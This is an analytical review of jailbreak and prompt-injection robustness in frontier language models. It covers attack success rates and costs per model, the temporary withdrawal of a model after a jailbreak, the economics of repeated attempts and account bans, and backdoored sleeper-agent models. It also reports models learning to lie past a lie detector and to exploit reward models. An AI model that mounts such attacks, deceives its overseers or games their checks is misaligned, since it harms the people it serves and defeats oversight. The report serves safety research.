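Figures from different testers are hard to compare because an hour of an expert's time is not equivalent to an hour of a bounty hunter's time or an hour of computation. In July 2026, FAR.AI avoided this problem by running the same attacks on the leading models of four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It reached each model through the company's ordinary API, so it tested any filters the company had in place as well as the model.

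The team collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced attacker chose another 500 combinations. There were 72 requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per field and continued only if at least four succeeded.

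| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as prices. The lowest was $24, for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result when it says that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every field. Under the technical report's criteria, an attack has to succeed in only one field, and even the expert-chosen attacks included no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

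The gap between the models is too large to be explained by scoring errors. A human check of 600 replies found that the automated judges counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The true number of jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the table shows. The judges did not check whether the answers were scientifically correct, so a successful attack may have produced inaccurate advice.

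The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The components can form more than 100 million different attacks. If a random sample of 1,000 contains no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or some 300,000 working attacks. Timm and colleagues also left out all methods that adjust their prompts to the model's replies because these cost more, even though they can be especially effective against well-defended models.

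FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although AISI's experts had earlier found one in six hours. OpenAI's repairs between the two tests may explain the difference, but so may the experts' freedom to adapt. Timm and colleagues consider a model that fails their test clearly insecure, but they present the test as a minimum standard that an insecure model could still pass.

In May 2026, FAR.AI had found even weaker protection in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports attacks on the model through DeepSeek's own interface. The model refused every harmful request made directly, but three simple attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every field, including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for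 an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged.

The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, unlike Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's tests. DeepSeek could add filters to its own service, but it cannot fix the copies people already downloaded.

### One harmful answer or a reliable method

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), head of a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reached a much gloomier conclusion about one of the models that had passed FAR.AI's test. He attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, and added Fable 5.1 some months later. The study describes even the best models as "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

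An uncensored open model wrote the attacks. Five models from different companies then judged each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful. For the first three kinds of attack, the success rates in the table are roughly the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through many versions of a prompt | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
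| Repeated rewriting after each refusal | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial test) | not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The results for Fable 5 are compatible with FAR.AI's because the two teams defined success differently. Franco recorded a success whenever an attack produced one harmful answer to one request, and the attacking model could write new prompts for every request. Timm and colleagues required a single fixed method to work on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a field. At a success rate of 5%, an attacker would get harmful answers to about four of the 72.

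The two studies also agree where their methods overlap. FAR.AI used only attacks that don't adapt, and in Franco's study, fixed templates, which don't adapt either, succeeded against Fable 5 in only 17 of about 47,000 attempts. Franco's requests covered many more subjects than FAR.AI's, from misinformation to copyright, but they succeeded at a rate close to zero when they asked for software exploits and ransomware, which Fable 5's filters are meant to stop.

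"Reliably breakable" is a fair description in the sense that someone who automatically tries thousands of harmful requests will get hundreds of harmful answers. Franco obtained 620 from Fable 5, usually after only one or two rounds of rewriting. But an attacker can't count on getting a particular answer, because the strongest attack failed on 95% of the requests. Someone who needs every step of a dangerous procedure can't switch to a different request when one fails, as someone who wants one insulting message can.

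The study provides some of the best evidence that models with strong filters remain vulnerable to requests for other kinds of harm. A single persuasive rewording succeeded against Fable 5.1 on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. The search succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 18.6% of requests involving child safety. These harms are also serious, but companies and institutes have publicly reported much less testing for them.

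Fable 5.1 was less robust overall than the older Fable 5, so a newer version is not always safer. But Franco used a stronger attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the difference. The exact rates also depend on the judges. One of the five classified only 20% of the apparent successes as harmful, while the others classified between 58% and 67% as harmful.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

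In June 2026, a single jailbreak led to the temporary withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, a widely used model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive work, and relied on stronger safeguards to prevent Fable 5's users from using the same abilities.

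The safeguards included classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to the less capable Opus 4.8 and told the user. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak.

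On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from both models, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It also argued that if governments recalled models over every narrow jailbreak, companies would have to stop releasing new models.

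The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts differ on how serious this was. *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, says that the jailbreak reportedly gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and that the White House was worried about China. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, had written code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

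If that comparison is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. The comparison is the right kind of evidence, but it comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake. Anthropic says it had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. A prompt could therefore get past them without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic says all the jailbreaks reported by then were of this kind.

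Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique and, as with the patches for KataGo, is little evidence of how well the defence will hold against the next attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that a later change to those filters had reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, which suggests that a large share of the earlier blocks had been false alarms.

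Anthropic never promised full robustness. It says making any model immune to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" and expects people to find more of them. It tries to keep jailbreaks narrow or hard to find, and to detect and fix them quickly. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much they let a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many harmful tasks they work for, how much effort it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain them. In June, Anthropic and the government had no such agreed standard.

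The public learned of this jailbreak because Amazon's researchers reported it and the government acted. A criminal who found a better one would have good reason to keep it secret, and a company can repair a weakness without announcing it. AISI's report also does not name the two systems it compared, and FAR.AI shares the details of its successful attacks only with companies, governments and established researchers. The number of known failures is therefore a minimum, and nobody outside the companies can tell how many others there have been.

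## What partial robustness is worth for safety

The value of a safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1% in ten attempts, 63% in 1,000, and more than 99% in 5,000. The value also depends on how much harm one success can do. An attacker who hijacks an assistant once may be able to empty a bank account, but someone planning a chemical attack may get little use from one harmful answer.

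### What repeated attempts achieve

If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice, *p* varies widely between requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests against versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. For any single request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the requests, it shrank much more slowly for most models, because some requests had such a small chance of success on each attempt that even a long run of attempts often failed.

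If the chance of getting an answer on each attempt were spread evenly across requests from 0 to 0.2%, the average would still be one in 1,000, but about 5% of requests would remain unanswered after 10,000 attempts at each. If every request had exactly the average chance, only one in 22,000 would.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the slow average decline as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the attacker's remaining failures by the same factor. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tried up to 10,000 altered copies of each request on small open models and found that this factor grows with the number of attempts. If so, a developer who fits a power law to a small test will underestimate how often patient attackers succeed. Biroli's formula, fitted to at most 100 altered copies, predicted the results for 10,000 well, but it does not cover attackers who learn from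 each reply.

Counting successes is also harder when there are many attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent the same requests repeatedly. A check that only looked for refusal phrases put the success rate at 100%, a language model judge put it at 50%, and an informal reading by hand put it at 42%. More attempts mean more chances for the judge to be wrong, as well as more chances for the attacker to succeed. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

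Account bans can reduce an attacker's chance of success much more. Suppose again that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, but that each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the attacker banned. The chance of succeeding before the ban is only about 9%, however long the attacker is willing to continue. With ten accounts, it rises to 61%, almost the original figure. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account, and disappears if the attacker runs an open model on their own hardware.

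Detection is easier if failed or successful attempts share a recognisable form. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced attacks that send many randomly altered copies of a request, found no clear pattern in which alterations worked, so attackers could not predict which copies would succeed and defenders could not easily recognise them. However, hundreds of slightly garbled requests sent in a burst from one account are much easier to notice than any one of them.

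### What a success costs

An attacker using a script may not care whether success takes ten attempts or 1,000, so several researchers now measure cost. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average cost of an attack by its success rate. If an attack costs five cents and one in 1,000 succeeds, each success costs $50 on average. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) analyzes the time to the first jailbreak the way medical researchers analyze the time to a relapse, which shows how the risk grows as the attacker spends more.

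*Risk Under Pressure* compares very different attacks by counting the arithmetic operations each one uses. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens. GCG, the attack that swaps tokens, tests 128 candidate prompts at every step, so each step takes far more computation than sending one prompt. The researchers gave each attack up to ten queries and recorded how much computation it had used per request, on average, by the time half the requests had succeeded. The table gives the results in trillions of operations.

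| Model | GCG | PAIR (rewording by a second model) | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after the first stage of fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

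An attacker will usually choose the method that takes the least effort, so the last column matters most. The larger Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much effort to attack with GCG as the smaller one, but less than three times as much with templates. Later training of Tulu 3 halved the effort needed for the template attack. Extra safety training for Qwen3 made two attacks slightly harder but made GCG much more effective, perhaps because the training used only natural-sounding prompts. After that training, the effort needed for a template attack varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with cybercrime among those that took the least.

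The researchers argue that defenders should try to make attacks impractical for realistic attackers, and need not achieve perfect robustness. That goal is sensible, but the models they tested are far from meeting it. Even GCG took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor to attack 200 requests, or about one to three minutes each. The study covers only small open models and includes no attacks designed around a particular defence. It measures computation but not the attacker's own time, the risk of arrest or the value of the answer, which may matter more.

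### Misuse

Making a model harder to attack prevents misuse only by people who would have made the effort required before but will not make the greater effort required now. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could estimate the number of such people. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

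The developer starts with a set of requests that a novice would need to make to cause a particular large-scale harm. Skilled testers, paid according to their success, try to get the answers while the developer records their hours. Banning testers would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to get a new one, which a separate team measures. The resulting curve shows how long it takes to get past the safeguards for any number of requests.

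The developer then estimates the expected harm per year as

$$R = a\,D\int_0^{\infty} p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the number of people who try each year and *D* is the damage if one succeeds. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time these people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards delay *p*(*t*) because people must spend some of their time on jailbreaking. The developer subtracts the harm expected without the assistant, since some people would succeed anyway.

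For example, suppose that a novice needs three months to succeed with an unguarded model and that jailbreaking adds another three. Suppose also that 100 people try each year, of whom 20 would persist for three months but only four for six. The safeguards then prevent 16 of 20 successes, even though all 100 people could have broken them eventually.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. The result depends heavily on how long would-be terrorists persist, and nobody has good data on that. The method still improves on reporting only the number of testing hours, because it shows which guesses matter.

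A universal jailbreak can quickly undo the gain from partial robustness, because once one person finds it, everybody else can copy it. Experts needed six hours to find one for GPT-5.5, which is less than four minutes per person if 100 people use it. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards and found that the yearly risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because novices still had a long project to complete. A developer who could repair the safeguards or withdraw the model within one month would be in time.

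The three-month delay comes from example settings, so it shows only that such a delay is possible. The calculation also assumes that novices gain nothing by asking more than a fixed number of questions a day. This may be true of someone who learns what to ask next only when an experiment fails. But an attacker who expects a repair has good reason to ask everything on the first day and save the answers.

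Repairs can be fast. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave defences one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each kind, and the researchers trained a safeguard classifier on them. Averaged over three models, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for the same kinds of jailbreak and more than 15-fold for variants the classifier had not seen, such as one using a different cipher. Refusals of ordinary requests hardly rose. The imitations accounted for much of the improvement, reducing the average success rate from 12% to about 1.3%.

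The researchers had chosen the variants in advance, so nobody was searching for a way around the repaired classifier. New attackers who did search for ways around the patched versions of KataGo often beat them. Developers also can't make a repair until somebody notices the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise harmful replies afterwards, and they accept that rapid repair is not enough where a single reply can cause great harm.

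Timm and colleagues also warn that terrorists stopped by one company's safeguards could look for another model that will help them. For any task that all four models they tested can do, an attacker only has to pay to get past the weakest safeguards, about $58 for Grok 4.5. Stronger safeguards therefore protect only against tasks that the models that are cheaper to break can't do. Those tasks may be the most dangerous ones, but a company cannot measure this protection by testing only its own model.

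### Whether a jailbroken model is still capable

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether jailbreaks damage a model's answers enough to make them useless, as some developers have hoped. Working at Anthropic, they tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced attackers, on five Claude models. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly in biology, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They asked each question in ten ways and counted the best result, as a careful attacker would.

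Under the jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6, given as much time to think as possible, lost only 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, which weaker models often fail to decode. Accuracy fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% under some of the jailbreaks. Jailbreaks may therefore reduce performance on long projects more than they reduced these multiple-choice scores.

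The averages also understate the danger, because an attacker can choose the best jailbreak. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that misleads safeguard classifiers, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got 92% to 100% of them past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, depending on the model. The versions of this attack that best evaded the classifier did no more damage to the answers than the others. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable, and their evidence supports this well for the strongest models.

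### Hijacked agents

Someone who hijacks an assistant through a prompt injection often doesn't care whose assistant it is. If a hidden instruction in an email works once in 10,000 times, sending it to a million people whose assistants read their email will hijack about 100 assistants. Sending the emails costs little, and the attacker doesn't need an account with the assistant's provider, so the provider can't stop the attack by banning one.

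Scale can help the defender too. An email provider can easily block a million copies of the same text, so the attacker has to vary the wording, and some versions will work less well. Defences that only reduce the success rate are still useful here because they reduce the number of victims. Across a million emails, cutting the rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 reduces the number of victims from 100 to 10.

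A test with a few hundred prompts will usually miss failures this rare. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to estimate the risk of some of them. They measured the probability of bad behaviour on each prompt, including prompts where it had never occurred, and looked at how the highest probabilities grew as they added prompts. They then extended a simple trend through the ten highest values to forecast the risk for much larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse across 90,000, the predicted risk of the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

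Jones and colleagues tested requests for dangerous information and some other unwanted behaviour, but not prompt injections. Their method also assumes that the prompts an assistant receives in use come from the same source as the test prompts. A company can use the method to anticipate accidents and unskilled attacks, but someone who studies the assistant and improves an attack will succeed more often than the trend predicts.

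The harm an attack can cause depends mostly on what the assistant is allowed to do. If ordinary software stops the assistant from sending money to new addresses, an attacker who fully controls the model still cannot make it do so. Where an assistant has to act freely on untrusted material and its actions are hard to reverse, a failure rate of one in 10,000 may be much too high.

### Misaligned models

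Adversarial training may also matter when there is no outside attacker. A model could behave well in every ordinary test and still do something catastrophic in a rare situation, for example if it saw a real chance to escape its developer's control. Ziegler and colleagues gave this as a reason for their work on the injury filter. Ordinary training corrects only the failures that come up, while adversarial training searches for situations that would cause catastrophic ones and corrects the model's behaviour there. If the search covers all such situations, the model should not fail catastrophically in use.

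The method requires a reliable way to recognise catastrophic actions during training, even if it is impractical to use on every action later. The search for inputs that cause such actions also has to be good enough. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that current techniques may not prevent every catastrophic failure, and their filter remained easy to beat.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, gives another reason for caution. The researchers trained language models to misbehave whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. They then found other prompts that caused the bad behaviour and trained the models not to misbehave on them. This worked for those prompts, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt contained the real trigger. The training had made them better at telling the trigger from imitations, so they looked safer than before.

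The researchers had planted that trigger, and a harmful tendency that arose by itself might be easier to remove. The result is still worrying, because it shows that a model's good behavior on the prompts a search has found may be no evidence of how it will behave on one the search missed. A failing input that nobody can find is no use to a criminal, but a misaligned model may encounter it without anyone searching for it. Such an input could be a real opportunity to seize power, which testers can only imitate, and a capable model may notice the difference.

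Robustness also matters for the systems that train and check a model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) argues that most plans for aligning AI use helper systems that can themselves be fooled. In the usual training method for chatbots, for example, a reward model learns to predict which replies people like, and the chatbot learns to give replies that the reward model scores highly. Any reply that wrongly gets a high score is an adversarial example for the reward model, and training will push the chatbot towards it even if the chatbot does not intend to exploit the error.

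The risk depends on whether the main system can exploit the helper and whether training rewards it for doing so. FAR.AI therefore rated the risk high for reward models and for oversight by AI, and lower for tools that only inspect a finished model. People can correct a reward model when they notice that it gave a bad reply a high score. But the main system may find the reward model's mistakes faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people too.

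Cundy and Gleave of FAR.AI later tested the argument in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), using a lie detector that reads a model's activations. In one of their examples, an executive asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant knows the app has shown unsuitable material to children. The model could score best by lying undetected, which earned 2 points, while telling the truth earned 1 and a detected lie lost 1.

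When the training method let models try out many replies of their own, some learned to exploit the lie detector and lied in over 85% of cases. But the same method produced honest models if the detector was accurate enough, or if the researchers kept the model close to its original behaviour. Training only on a fixed set of replies kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detector accuracy. So a model trained against an imperfect overseer may exploit it, as FAR.AI feared, but this isn't inevitable.

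Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in its own test, the share of replies that were undetected lies fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still high given how well the detector did in its test. When the detector's training data differed from the model's, it could catch as many lies only by flagging far too many honest replies.

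### When imperfect layers are enough

People who are content with partial robustness can make a strong case. An attacker has to get past every layer of defense, and if three layers each stop 90% of attacks independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through. Failed attempts leave traces, so the defender can ban the attacker and repair the weakness. Most large harms need many successes over weeks or months, which gives the defender time to respond. Timm and colleagues compare good safeguards to an aircraft that can land safely after one engine fails. Nobody demands an engine that cannot fail, and insisting on perfect models would mean giving up many benefits for a standard that no other technology meets.

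The opposing case is strongest for uses where a single failure could do irreversible harm. The figure of one in 1,000 holds only if the layers fail independently, but an attacker looks for attacks that defeat all of them at once. If the same attacks fool all three layers, one in ten gets through. Testing also cannot show the reliability such uses need. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million times, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, and even then the result applies only to inputs like those in the test. Redwood's final filter missed two injuries in about 100,000 ordinary story snippets, yet people with a simple tool could get an injury past it in under half an hour on average.

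Both arguments can be right, but about different uses. Which one applies depends mostly on how many successes an attacker needs and how quickly harm follows. A company has time to fix the flaw if a plot takes dozens of answers and three months of laboratory work, but not if the attack triggers an irreversible payment. It also matters whether the company can link repeated attempts to one person, and whether that person could get the same help elsewhere.

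A company can measure whether its layers of defense fail together. It can have skilled attackers try to get past all the layers at once and compare their success rate with the rate expected if the layers failed independently. The comparison is most informative if the attackers know how every layer works.

A shop's chatbot that can grant refunds of up to $20 is an easy case. The shop can count its losses, set a daily limit and accept a failure rate of one in 1,000. Biological weapons are a harder case. An attacker must complete many steps, which favours the defender, but one success could do enormous damage, and estimates of how many people would try are little better than guesses. An AI system that helps train or supervise its successors is harder still. Its developer would need to know how often the system misses a deception, but can measure this only on deceptions that someone has already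 identified by other means.
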